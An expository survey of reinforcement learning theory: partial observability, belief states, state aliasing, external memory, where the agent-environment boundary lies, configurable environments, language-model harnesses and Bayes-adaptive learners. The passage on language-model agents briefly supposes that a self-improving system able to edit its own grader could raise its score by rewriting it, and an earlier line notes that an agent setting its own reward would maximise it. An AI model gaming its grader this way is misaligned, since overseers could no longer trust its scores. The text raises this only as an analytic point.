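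The second effect also interferes with learning. Suppose the agent walks right 90 per cent of the time. It is usually in the right-hand room, so walking right earns it $-0.8$ on average and walking left earns 0.8. For an agent that tosses a fair coin, both actions earn 0 on average. The rooms are the same in both cases, but an agent that treats its observation as the state would draw different conclusions about what its actions do. Singh and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges in such problems if the agent explores with a fixed random policy, but the values it converges to depend on that policy, whereas in an MDP they don't, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

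### Beliefs as states

An agent that remembers its whole history can do as well as anyone could without seeing the state. But the history grows at every step. The standard remedy is to compress it into a belief state, a list that gives the probability of each hidden state in the light of everything the agent has seen and done. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent updates its belief $b$ with Bayes' rule:

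$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_s P(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}$$

The sum is the chance that the action led to $s'$, given where the agent thought it was. The agent multiplies this by the chance of seeing $o$ there, then divides by a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) give an example with four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look the same. An attempt to move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. If the agent can't move because it is at the end of the row, it stays put. The agent starts with a belief of one third for each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and doesn't see the goal, its beliefs for those squares are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it moves east again and still doesn't see the goal, they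 are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

Nothing else in the history would help the agent predict what comes next, so the belief has the Markov property. The modeller can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP, whose reward for an action is the average of the original rewards weighted by the belief:

$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$$

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that $\rho$ is the reward the agent can really expect, even though it seems to reward the agent merely for believing that it is somewhere good. The agent can't choose its beliefs. They come from Bayes' rule and a correct model, so they match the true frequencies.

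In the two rooms, an agent with no idea where it is starts with a belief of one half for each. If it walks right, it knows that it is now in the right room, because it either walked through or was there already. From then on it is always certain. Let $b$ be the probability of the left room. Walking right earns $2b-1$ on average and leads to a future worth $0.9\times10=9$, while walking left earns $1-2b$ and leads to the same future. The optimal value is therefore

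$$V(b)=8+2\max(b,\,1-b),$$

which is 10 when the agent is certain and 9 when it has no idea. The policy that achieves this is "walk away from the wall you are more likely to be facing", or in other words walk right if the left room is more likely and left if it isn't. Its actions alternate, but the rule never changes and needs no clock. It is a stationary policy over beliefs, and it is best from every belief, so "optimal everywhere" has a meaning again.

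The belief MDP also accounts for the value of information. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) uses the tiger problem as a test. The agent stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. It can accept a small penalty to listen, and it then hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Listening changes the agent's belief about where the tiger is, and therefore the value of opening each door, without changing what is behind them.

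The optimal policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, when it is 97 per cent sure where the tiger is, and then open the other door. An agent can follow this policy by keeping count, without calculating any probabilities. Cassandra and colleagues draw the whole policy as a graph with five nodes.

### What beliefs cost

Even with two hidden states, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a solver can't go through them one by one. For a fixed number of steps, it can instead compare plans, each of which specifies an action for every possible sequence of observations. The tiger problem has three actions and two observations, which gives about 618 trillion plans for five steps. Solvers can discard nearly all of them early, but Cassandra and colleagues cite a proof that the problem with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete,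 which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. *Partial Observability*, a set of lecture slides for Sutton and Barto's textbook, lists the version with no time limit as undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case exactly. With discounting, a solver can still get arbitrarily close to the best value. The largest problem Cassandra and colleagues tried in 1994 had 23 states, and in 2012 Spaan still described exact solutions as feasible only for small problems.

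The update also requires $P$ and $O$, which a learning agent doesn't have at the start. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, therefore study agents that keep a simpler summary, the agent state $z$, and update it by a rule that needs no model of the environment:

$$z_{t+1}=\phi(z_t,\,o_{t+1},\,a_t)$$

The agent state might be a window containing the last few observations and actions, or the internal activity of a recurrent neural network.

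Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions under which the agent loses nothing by using the summary $z$ in place of its full history. Given $z$ and the next action, the rest of the history must not improve the prediction of the reward or of the next $z$. A belief state meets both conditions, as does the agent's last action in the two-room example, but a window of recent observations usually doesn't.

If the conditions fail, the agent is in the same position as the one that couldn't tell the rooms apart, and it may do better by randomizing its actions or changing its rule over time than by following any fixed deterministic rule. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* proves that an agent that can change its rule over time gains nothing more by also randomizing.

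*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example in which an agent does better when its rule can also depend on the time step. The agent moves along an endless row of cells and sees only which of two colours its cell has. In cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward. In all other cells, the other action does. The wrong action gives a reward of −1 and sends the agent back to the first cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest possible return is 10, and the best stationary deterministic rule based on colour earns 4.02. The best rule that repeats every three steps earns 7.48, and the best that repeats every nine steps earns 9.61. A longer cycle can be worse. The best four-step rule earns 6.18, less than the best three-step rule, because a four-step cycle can't reproduce a three-step one.

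### When the policy blurs states that the agent can see

An agent can see the state perfectly and still be unable to act on it. Suppose each of the two rooms has a sign with its name, and the agent always reads it correctly. Its policy has the same form as the courier's, with a single parameter $\theta$, and it walks right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The room doesn't appear in this formula, so the agent is equally likely to walk right in both rooms. If $\theta$ is very large, its return is at best close to $-8$, and if $\theta=0$, its return is 0. The environment is an ordinary MDP with an optimal stationary policy worth 10, but no value of $\theta$ gives that policy.

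State aliasing, in which a policy cannot tell two states apart, can affect any parameterised policy. Such a policy calculates its action probabilities from a list of features $f(s)$, so two states with the same features get the same probabilities. As long as $f$ is fixed, the modeller can describe the situation exactly as a POMDP in which the observation is $f(s)$. Singh and colleagues built their counterexamples from POMDPs of this kind, where each observation stands for a group of states, so all of their results apply here. The best parameterised policy may need to be random, a policy that uses a clock or memory may do better, and there may be no single choice of parameters that is best from every state.

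A neural network learns its own features, which makes aliasing a matter of degree. A large network may be able to separate all the states that matter, while a small one may have to merge some states to separate others. Singh and colleagues warn that a little confusion can do more than a little harm, as it did in their example, where only two states were confused.

The optimality theorem therefore supports current practice less than it first appears to. It justifies ignoring the past if the search covers all stationary policies. Researchers who use neural networks search only the stationary policies that their network can represent, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that smaller set.

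### Memory on the other side of the interface

The agent in the two rooms has to remember only the direction of its last step. It could store this internally, or leave a mark on the floor and look at it before the next step.

In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling (1999) gave a policy with no memory of its own a few bits of external memory. The agent sees the bits' current values as part of its observation and has actions that change them. They compare this to writing a shopping list, or leaving a book by the door so as not to forget it.

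The main example is a cart that picks up a load at one end of a track and drops it off at the other. The cart can't see whether it is loaded, so in the middle of the track it can't tell which way to go. It can solve this with one bit of memory, which it sets at the unloading point and clears at the loading point. It drives towards the loading point when the bit is set and back to the unloading point when the bit is clear.

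Writing to memory can be a separate action, which takes the agent an extra step each time. Or every ordinary action can come in one version for each possible content of the memory. This takes no extra time, but with ten bits it turns four actions into 4,096. Peshkin and colleagues used separate actions and a single bit. On a track with five positions, they ran two learning algorithms, SARSA and VAPS, 50 times each, with 1,000 trips per run. Most runs found the shortest possible trip of nine steps. They then added a second loading point where picking up a load led to a penalty. VAPS still came close to the optimum every time, but SARSA didn't. When an exploratory mistake ruined a trip, SARSA assigned equal blame to every action along the way, while VAPS assigned more to the unusual one.

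The policy that solves the cart problem has two correct descriptions, and the cart makes the same movements under both. If the bits belong to the agent, the agent has a memory and its choices depend on its history. If they belong to the environment, the agent follows a stationary policy and its observations determine which way it goes.

### Traces that work as memory

Peshkin and colleagues gave their agent actions that only wrote to memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether an agent without such actions can use ordinary features of its surroundings as memory.

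Martin and colleagues define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a particular other observation earlier. For example, a reader who folds the corner of a page to mark her place knows, when she later sees the folded corner, that she saw that page unfolded before. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, the agent can drop at least one earlier observation from it without losing any information about what it will observe next, because the artifact already determines the dropped observation.

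The theorem is about the length of histories and doesn't show that an agent can manage with a smaller memory, so the paper tests this separately. It measures an agent's capacity by the number of weights the agent can learn, and compares the agent's performance with that of agents of the same design in a copy of the environment where the artifacts are no longer reliable. An agent "externalizes memory" if no agent of equal or smaller capacity in the copy can match its performance. The experiments test whether an agent that sees a path does at least as well as a larger agent that doesn't.

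The agents had to find a hidden goal in a 13-by-13 grid. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black and white pixels, and the agent saw an image centred on the cell it was in. The agent received a reward of 1 only when it reached the goal, so the total reward is the number of times it did so. The table gives averages over 30 runs for agents that used linear Q-learning, in which the estimated value of an action is a weighted sum of the pixels.

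| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Slightly longer path | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
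| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

Agents that could see the shortest path did better with 16 weights per action than agents that couldn't see it did with 64, so Martin and colleagues estimate that the path replaced up to 48 weights per action. Deep Q-networks also benefited, though less. Seeing the path increased arrivals from 3,658 to 4,313 for a network with three layers of 16 units.

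Even the path that veers away from the goal raised the 400-weight agent's score from 6,434 to 9,143, probably because any distinctive mark makes cells easier to tell apart. The 16-weight agent sees only the 16 pixels in the middle of its cell. About a tenth of the background pixels are black, so if they are scattered independently, around 30 of the 169 cells look completely blank to this agent, and it can't tell them apart. A painted path reduces this aliasing by giving some cells a distinctive mark. Agents with more weights also see a larger part of the image, which makes it hard to separate the effect of capacity from the effect of seeing more.

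The designers painted the fixed paths and landmarks in advance, so only the last row of the table tests marks left by the agent itself. In that row, each move leaves a noisy trail that gradually fades, and the agent gets no reward for making or following it. The 256-weight agent with a trail reached the goal 7,599 times, against 6,434 for the 400-weight agent without one, which meets the test for external memory. But part of that difference arises because agents without a trail did worse with 400 weights than with 256. With 256 weights, the agent reached the goal about 760 more times with a trail than without one, a difference of 1.4 standard errors. There is strong evidence that visible marks can make up for a small agent, but still only weak evidence that an agent can benefit from its own tracks.

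## Where the line between agent and environment is drawn

The memory bit that solved the cart problem could count as part of the agent or the environment, and the cart made the same trips either way. Sutton and Barto's textbook has a rule for such cases in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which counts anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of the environment.

### What the agent controls

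The rule draws the line well inside a robot's casing. The courier's controller can choose the voltage it sends to a wheel motor, but not how fast the wheel turns, which also depends on the battery, the load and the mud. The motor and the wheel therefore belong to the environment. The chapter treats a person's muscles and skeleton the same way.

Sensors are also outside the agent. The controller can point a camera at the gate, but it can't choose what the picture shows. If it could, it would learn nothing about the gate from the picture.

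The chapter places the computation of the reward outside the agent, even though a chip inside the robot may do it, just as an animal's body presumably computes the animal's own rewards. It does so because the reward defines the task. A courier that could set its own reward would give itself the highest possible number at every step, whichever road it took.

The line between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, regardless of what the agent knows. The chapter's example is a person who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works but still can't solve it.

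But the rule can't locate the line by itself, because what an agent controls depends on which actions the modeller has chosen. One of the chapter's exercises considers where to draw the line when someone drives a car. The actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and steering wheel, torques on the tyres, or choices of destination. If they are pedal movements, the engine is part of the environment. If they are tyre torques, the engine is on the agent's side, and the modeller has to assume that it always delivers the chosen torque. The exercise leaves open whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these choices. According to the chapter, choosing the states, actions and rewards settles the boundary in practice. One robot can even contain several agents with different boundaries. For example, a high-level agent's decisions can form part of the state for a low-level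 agent that carries them out.

Taken literally, the rule also places most of the learner outside the agent. The courier can't change its step size, the formula that turns $\theta$ into a probability, or the procedure that updates $\theta$. Yet the same chapter defines the agent as "the learner and decision maker", which seems to include all of these. So once the actions are fixed, the rule makes clear which side of the line motors and cameras fall on, but not where learning belongs.

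### The shrunken game screen

Jiang (2019) shows in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that some central quantities of reinforcement learning theory depend on where the modeller draws the line between agent and environment.

Jiang's main example is a program that learns to play Atari games. The game produces a high-resolution picture, which the program shrinks before passing it to a neural network. The network estimates the optimal value function $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The states are the small pictures if we treat the shrinking step as part of the environment, and the full-size pictures if we treat it as part of the agent.

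Suppose two full-size pictures differ only in a bullet one pixel wide, and they shrink to the same small picture. With full-size states, $Q^*$ can have a different value for each. With small ones, it has a single value for both. (If the small pictures leave out something that matters, Jiang uses histories of small pictures as the states, so the environment is still an MDP.)

The program does the same calculations and ends up with the same weights under both descriptions, but the theory about it changes. Many proofs that a learning algorithm works assume that the network can represent $Q^*$ exactly, a condition called realizability. The same network in the same game can meet this condition under one description but not the other.

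The smallest version of the problem has one step, one action, and two equally likely contexts, A and B. The reward is 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner's only candidate value function predicts 0.5 everywhere, so the learner can't tell A from B. Someone who leaves the difference between A and B out of the model would describe the same situation as a single context with a reward decided by a fair coin.

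| | Two contexts | One context |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 in A, 0 in B | 1 or 0, by coin toss |
| True value function | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| The learner's candidate | 0.5 in both | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error of the candidate | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed expected reward | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row comes from a standard kind of guarantee for the learned policy $\hat\pi$:

$$v^{\hat\pi}\;\ge\; v^*-2\sqrt{C\,(\epsilon+\epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

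Here $v^*$ is the best possible expected reward, which is 0.5 in both columns. $C$ measures how well the data cover the available actions, and it equals 1 because there is only one action. The error from limited data, $\epsilon$, is 0. The last term, $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$, is the mean squared error of the best candidate. With two contexts, the guarantee is $0.5-2\sqrt{0.25}=-0.5$, which is uninformative because the reward is never below 0. The learner earns 0.5 on average in both columns.

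### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the boundary

Jiang instead states every assumption in terms of quantities that stay the same when the boundary moves, namely the outputs of the learner's candidate functions and their averages over data the learner could collect. In the one-step problem, the usual assumption is that some candidate gives the right expected reward in every context. Jiang assumes only that some candidate $f^*$ is right on average over the mix of contexts and actions that each of the learner's possible policies would produce. The constant 0.5 satisfies this condition in both columns.

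Being right on average is not enough, because the algorithm picks the candidate with the smallest squared error. Suppose the reward is 0.5 in both contexts. One candidate predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, which is right on average. The other predicts 0.6 in both, which isn't. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, so the algorithm picks the wrong one. Jiang therefore adds a condition: any other candidate's squared error must exceed that of $f^*$ by exactly the mean squared difference between the two functions. The guarantee then becomes

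$$v^{\hat\pi}\;\ge\; v^{\pi_{f^*}}-2\sqrt{C\epsilon},$$

which gives 0.5 under either description. Jiang proves a similar result for fitted Q-iteration, a many-step algorithm that serves as a prototype for deep Q-networks.

The new guarantee compares the learner with the policy that follows from $f^*$ instead of the optimal policy. This change is hard to avoid, because the optimal policy and its value also depend on the boundary. Suppose a simulator of the courier's world draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each trip, and the river road leads to the shop if $u$ is below 0.8. The programmer could make the hill road lead to the shop when $u$ is below 0.2, or when $u$ is at least 0.8. A courier that can't see $u$ can't tell the two programs apart, and its best return is 3.79 in both. But if the modeller includes the random-number generator in a state the agent can see, the optimal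 return is 3.79 in the first program and 4.74 in the second, because in the second exactly one road leads to the shop on every trip. The expected return of a fixed policy from the usual starting point doesn't have this problem, since anyone can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results.

Moving the random numbers into the state can also make imitation learning fail. Researchers have trained neural networks to copy planners that save a game's memory, try out actions from that point and then restore it. If the saved memory includes the random-number generator, the planner can in effect see random outcomes in advance. Jiang gives an extreme example in which a task ends with a reward of 1 with probability $p$, which depends on the agent's earlier actions but is always at least 0.5. The ending can also be described as a move to one of two states. With probability $p$ the game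 moves to a state where pressing "left" earns 1, and otherwise to one where pressing "right" does. A learner that can't tell these states apart should try to raise $p$ and then press "left". An expert that can tell them apart always earns 1, so it has no reason to raise $p$, and its demonstrations are useless to the learner.

Jiang proves that, in general, the learner's data can't show whether the usual assumption holds. If there are so many contexts that none is likely to appear twice, fixed rewards of 0 and 1 scattered among them look just like coin tosses. Someone who could return to exactly the same state could check whether the reward repeated, but what counts as the same state depends on where the boundary is drawn.

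The alternative also has limits. Jiang calls the general criterion for a boundary-invariant analysis "not perfectly rigorous". The assumptions of such an analysis can be tested in principle, but they cover every candidate function and every mix of data that the learner's policies could produce, so checking them fully would take an enormous amount of computation. Jiang also doesn't want researchers to give up the older analyses, whose stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier.

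### Is being an agent relative to a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices made by the person asking, which they call a reference frame. Following an account by Barandiaran and colleagues, they count a system as an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on the frame.

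On the boundary, Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's results and an example from Niels Bohr, in which a person holding a stick could count as ending at the hand or at the tip of the stick. An obvious reply is that these are two different systems, and whether each is an agent doesn't depend on who is asking. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may seem different in kind from the other conditions, but say their argument doesn't rest on it alone.

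Another reply is that some boundaries are wrong. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a case from the philosophers Clark and Chalmers. Inga remembers the address of a museum, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps it in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is equally part of his thinking. Adams and Aizawa objected that being connected to a mind doesn't make something part of it. The control rule doesn't help settle this, because Inga can't remember or forget at will, so the rule would put her own memory outside her too.

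Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute the clean boundary between agent and environment to the Markov assumption. They argue that when the world doesn't provide a Markov state, an agent has to build one, partly by arranging its surroundings, and that the agent is then hard to separate from what it has arranged. They acknowledge that the full history always forms a Markov state, so a modeller who uses histories can keep the boundary clear, but the states become very large.

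The condition about the source of action distinguishes a bird flapping its wings from a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball. Abel and colleagues rely here on work by Kenton and colleagues, whose method finds agents in a causal model but can give different answers depending on which variables the model includes. There are still good reasons to prefer some variables over others. A model of the wall that leaves out the wrecking ball, for example, wrongly predicts what happens if someone stops the crane.

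The case for goals is stronger. Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers face the same difficulty when they try to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour, because a reward of zero for everything is consistent with whatever the agent does. Experiments can narrow the possibilities. For example, turning the dial would show that the thermostat is broken. But no experiment can rule out the zero reward, so the observer still needs another principle, such as a preference for goals that help to predict behaviour.

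Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A courier with a stationary policy adapts in the sense that it acts differently in different states, but it always responds to the same state in the same way. If the agent includes the procedure that updates $\theta$, its response to the same state also changes. Whether the courier adapts therefore depends on what kind of change counts, but once that is specified, the answer is a matter of fact.

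Even if every premise holds, the conclusion needs another step. Abel and colleagues treat agency as the combination of the conditions and infer that agency must depend on the frame because the conditions do. But a rock might fail at least one condition in every frame, though not always the same one, and then it would not be an agent in any frame. Abel and colleagues say that they have no formal proof and no precise definition of a frame. A weaker claim is enough for reinforcement learning: a statement about what an agent can do, or whether it learns, is unclear until someone specifies which components belong to the agent.

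### Choosing the environment

The usual formulation takes the environment as given and the policy as something to choose. This too is a modelling decision. Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018), in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, study environments that someone can partly adjust, such as a car with a choice of tyres and engine settings. A configurable MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities $P$ with a collection $\mathcal{P}$ of available ones. The task is to find the best combination of environment and policy:

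$$(P^*,\pi^*)\in\arg\max_{P\in\mathcal{P},\;\pi\in\Pi}J^{P,\pi}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies the agent can follow and $J^{P,\pi}$ is the expected return.

Suppose the courier's owner can pay to clear one road. Clearing the river road raises the chance of reaching the shop from 0.8 to 0.95, and clearing the hill road raises it from 0.2 to 0.9. The best combination is to clear the river road and take it, for a return of 4.50. But if the courier currently takes the hill road every time, the owner does better by clearing the hill road. The hill road is then better than the uncleared river road, so the courier stays on it and the return remains 4.26.

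Metelli and colleagues warn that a poor policy can mislead the search for the best environment, and vice versa. In each round, their algorithm, Safe Policy-Model Iteration, adjusts the policy, the environment or both, whichever gives the largest guaranteed improvement. The guarantee prevents setbacks, but it would still leave the courier stuck, because neither change helps without the other.

Metelli (2020), in *Exploiting Environment Configurability in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that if the owner could change everything, the problem would reduce to an ordinary MDP in which each action also specifies the next state. The solutions can be absurd. For example, if every step that starts at the shop earned 1, the owner would make every step lead to the shop. Starting from the depot, the courier would get a return of 9 whichever road it chose. Metelli therefore recommends limiting the choice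 to a few parameters, just as a racing team can adjust the angle of a wing but not the laws of physics.

Separating the environment's settings from the agent's actions is also useful in practice, even when everyone has the same goal. Changing the environment usually costs more than taking an action, happens less often, and may be someone else's job. That person may also have different goals, like a supermarket manager who arranges the shelves so that customers spend more.

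Changing the environment can help show what an agent controls. If one parameter of a policy stays at zero, the agent may be unable to change it, or may have no reason to. *Policy Space Identification in Configurable Environments* (2019) proposes altering the environment so that a different value would be better, then checking whether the agent responds. If a courier never takes the hill road, for example, the owner could clear that road and see whether the courier starts using it. Gupta suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the line between actions and observations can move as an agent's control and understanding grow, so the answer may change over time.

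### Translating between versions of the problem

Researchers who agree on where the line is can still disagree about the rules on each side of it, such as whether the agent or the environment goes first, which rewards are allowed, and whether either side may use chance. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when agents built for one version of reinforcement learning can be converted to another without changing which of them do better. They list turn order among the open questions but analyse only the use of chance, and the environment goes first in all of their versions.

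Each translation turns every old agent into a new agent, and every new environment into an old environment where the original agents can be compared. The translation is faithful if one agent does better than another in the old environment exactly when its converted form does better than the other's in the new one.

The agent and the environment can each be deterministic or stochastic, which gives four versions and 12 possible translations between them. Alexander and Pedersen prove that five of these translations exist. All five either start from the version with deterministic agents and stochastic environments or end at the version with stochastic agents and deterministic environments. This is because a deterministic agent can be treated as a stochastic one that gives a single action a probability of 1. A deterministic environment can be treated as stochastic in the same way, but environments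 have to be converted in the opposite direction to agents.

The other seven translations are impossible, and the proof for the one from the fully stochastic version to the fully deterministic version shows why. Mixing a worse agent with a better one in different proportions can produce infinitely many stochastic agents, each slightly better than the last and all worse than the better of the two. Alexander and Pedersen allow only whole-number rewards, so every total reward in the fully deterministic version is a whole number. There are only finitely many whole numbers between any two totals, too few for each converted agent to have a different total.

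Alexander and Pedersen don't know whether the result holds with fractional rewards. The proof also uses plain sums of rewards, so it doesn't cover discounted returns, which need not be whole numbers. The result is a good reason to state which version a theorem is about, but weak evidence that the versions differ much in practice.

### The boundary in language-model agents

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Phronix* (2026) points out that the model retains nothing between calls, so it can use earlier information only if the new prompt includes it. For long tasks, developers surround the model with software called a harness, which assembles each prompt, runs the tool calls in the model's output, stores notes and calls the model again.

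If the actions are the pieces of text that the model produces, the control rule puts the whole harness in the environment. Several recent papers put it in the agent. *EnvHarness* (2026) uses the equation "Agent = Model + Harness", and *Phronix* likewise says that the loop around the model is what makes an agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, argues that agency comes from the model's connection with memory, tools and the rest of the harness, not from the model alone. By contrast, *HARBOR* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes the harness as an external structure, including instructions, tools and stored state, through which the agent works.

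These descriptions lead to different accounts of the same result. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) asks why performance can improve when the model stays fixed and only the guidance and control around it change. It counts prompts, memory and "agent-owned tools" as part of the agent, so by its account the agent has improved. In *HARBOR*'s terms, the same agent would have better surroundings. The paper treats tools as the agent's if the agent starts with them or builds them during a run, and it keeps each environment's specification fixed when comparing agents.

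The harness plays the same role in training as the shrinking step in Jiang's Atari example. *OpenForgeRL* (2026), which trains language-model agents by reinforcement learning, starts from an ordinary MDP with a policy $\pi_\theta$. It then wraps the policy in a harness $\mathcal{H}$, so the model no longer receives the raw history of the task. Each training pair $(\mathcal{H}(s_t),a_t)$ consists of a prompt from the harness and the model's response. *OpenForgeRL* uses the word "agent" for the policy inside the harness. For the weights being trained, the harness functions as an environment because it determines the model's input. If the harness omits the details that distinguish two situations, the model can't tell them apart.

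The control rule matters most for the reward. *SIA* (2026), which describes a system that improves both its harness and its model's weights, lists the parts of an agent as the model, the system prompt, the code that runs tools, the code that extracts answers, and the grader that computes the reward. Sutton and Barto's rule would put the grader outside the agent. The two descriptions differ only in wording as long as nothing in the system can alter the grader. But if the improvement process could edit every listed part, it could raise its score by rewriting the grader instead of doing the task better.

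Developers can also adjust the environment. *EnvHarness* adds a software layer that changes the environment's states, rules or observations, for example to make a task longer or to practise a single skill. This is close to a configurable MDP. The environment may itself contain a language model. A diagram in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows language models supplying both the agent's policy and the environment's transitions and rewards. If the agent and environment shared one set of weights, each training update would change the environment along with the policy.

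## How to model an agent that learns

Suppose an agent has two turns and chooses between two slot machines on each turn. The safe machine always pays 0.5. The risky machine pays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, and the agent knows only that every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. There is no discounting, so the return is the sum of the two payments.

Every memoryless policy has an expected return of 1. Averaged over the possible values of $p$, the risky machine pays 0.5, the same as the safe one. An agent that ignores the result of its first turn can therefore expect 0.5 from each turn, even if it uses a clock or tosses coins. An agent with memory can do better by trying the risky machine first and staying with it only if it pays. Half of first tries succeed, and a success makes high values of $p$ more likely, which raises the chance of a second success to 2/3.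 After a failure, the agent takes the safe 0.5. Its expected return is

$$\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac23+\frac12\cdot\frac12=\frac{13}{12}.$$

This doesn't contradict the optimality theorem. For any given $p$, the problem is an MDP with a single state, and the optimal policy is to use the better machine every time. An agent that knew $p$ would earn 1.25 on average. But "always risky" is right for some values of $p$ and "always safe" for others, and a policy based only on the current state has no information about which case applies. Over a longer run, a good learner would usually settle on one of these two policies, so a stationary policy can describe its eventual behavior but not how it learns.

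The theorem about memoryless copies doesn't help either. For a given $p$, the learner uses the risky machine on its second turn with probability $p$. A memoryless policy that starts with the risky machine and then uses it again with probability $p$ has the same expected return. But writing down that policy requires knowing $p$, which the agent doesn't know.

### Adding the counts to the state

The modeller can again describe the learner as a stationary policy by adding what the learner has seen to the state. Here the state must include the number of turns left and the numbers of successes $s$ and failures $f$ on the risky machine. If every value of $p$ was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next try succeeds is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. The table gives the expected total from each choice, assuming that the agent chooses well afterwards.

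| Results so far | Turns left | Safe machine now | Risky machine now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 13/12 |
| One success | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| One failure | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

An agent that picks the larger number in each row is following a stationary, deterministic policy, and it behaves exactly like the learner.

Researchers call the enlarged problem a Bayes-adaptive MDP. In general, its state consists of the original state and a count of how often each action in each state has led to each next state. It is a special case of the belief MDP, because the unknown probabilities act as a hidden state that never changes.

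The enlarged problem lets us calculate the value of exploration. If the safe machine paid 5/9 instead of 1/2, the agent would be indifferent between the two machines on its first turn, even though the risky one pays only 1/2 on average. The difference, 1/18, is the most the agent would give up on that turn to learn more about $p$. The information would be worth more if more turns were left.

One drawback is size, since ten risky machines have about $5\times10^{21}$ possible sets of counts after 100 tries. Another is that somebody has to choose the starting probabilities, called the prior. Suppose the agent starts as pessimistic as if it had already seen the risky machine fail twice. Even a success would raise its estimate only to 2/5, so with two turns it never tries the machine and never gets the evidence that might correct its pessimism. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement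 Learning*, proves that a badly chosen prior can make Bayesian agents misbehave drastically in a much larger class of environments.

The enlarged MDP also moves the learning from the agent to the environment. Bayes' rule is now part of the transition probabilities, and the policy only has to look up the current counts. This is convenient for calculating the best possible learner, but it doesn't describe an agent that learns another way, such as by Q-learning.

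### Agents as functions of their history

A more general approach, developed by Marcus Hutter and others, drops the Markov assumption for both halves. In Leike's version, an agent is a function from histories to action probabilities. An environment is a function from a history and an action to the probabilities of the next percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Writing $h_k$ for the history before step $k$, $a_k$ for the action and $e_k$ for the percept, the probability of a whole run is a product with one factor from each side at every step:

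$$\Pr(a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t)=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_k)\,\nu(e_k\mid h_k,a_k)$$

The agent and the environment now have the same form. An MDP is the special case in which the environment's function $\nu$ uses only the last observation and the current action, and a stationary policy is the one in which the agent's function $\pi$ uses only the last observation. Leike remarks that the MDP framework requires the agent to be more powerful than the environment, since a learning agent's actions depend on more than the last observation and action.

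An environment of this kind is at least as general as a POMDP, and it may contain traps the agent can't escape. This generality makes "optimal" hard to define. If the agent knows the environment, the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. If the environment could be any member of a large class, a policy that does better in one environment may do worse in another. No policy for the slot machines is best both when $p=0.2$ and when $p=0.9$. For this reason, Leike deliberately leaves the general problem vague and treats how to define "optimal" as a separate question.

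In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) also define an agent as a function from histories to action probabilities, and they see "no real distinction between an agent and a policy". To describe learning, they add a set of simpler agents, called a basis, and a learning rule that chooses one of them after each history. For the slot machines, the basis could contain "always risky" and "always safe". The learning rule starts with "always risky" and switches to "always safe" after a failure.

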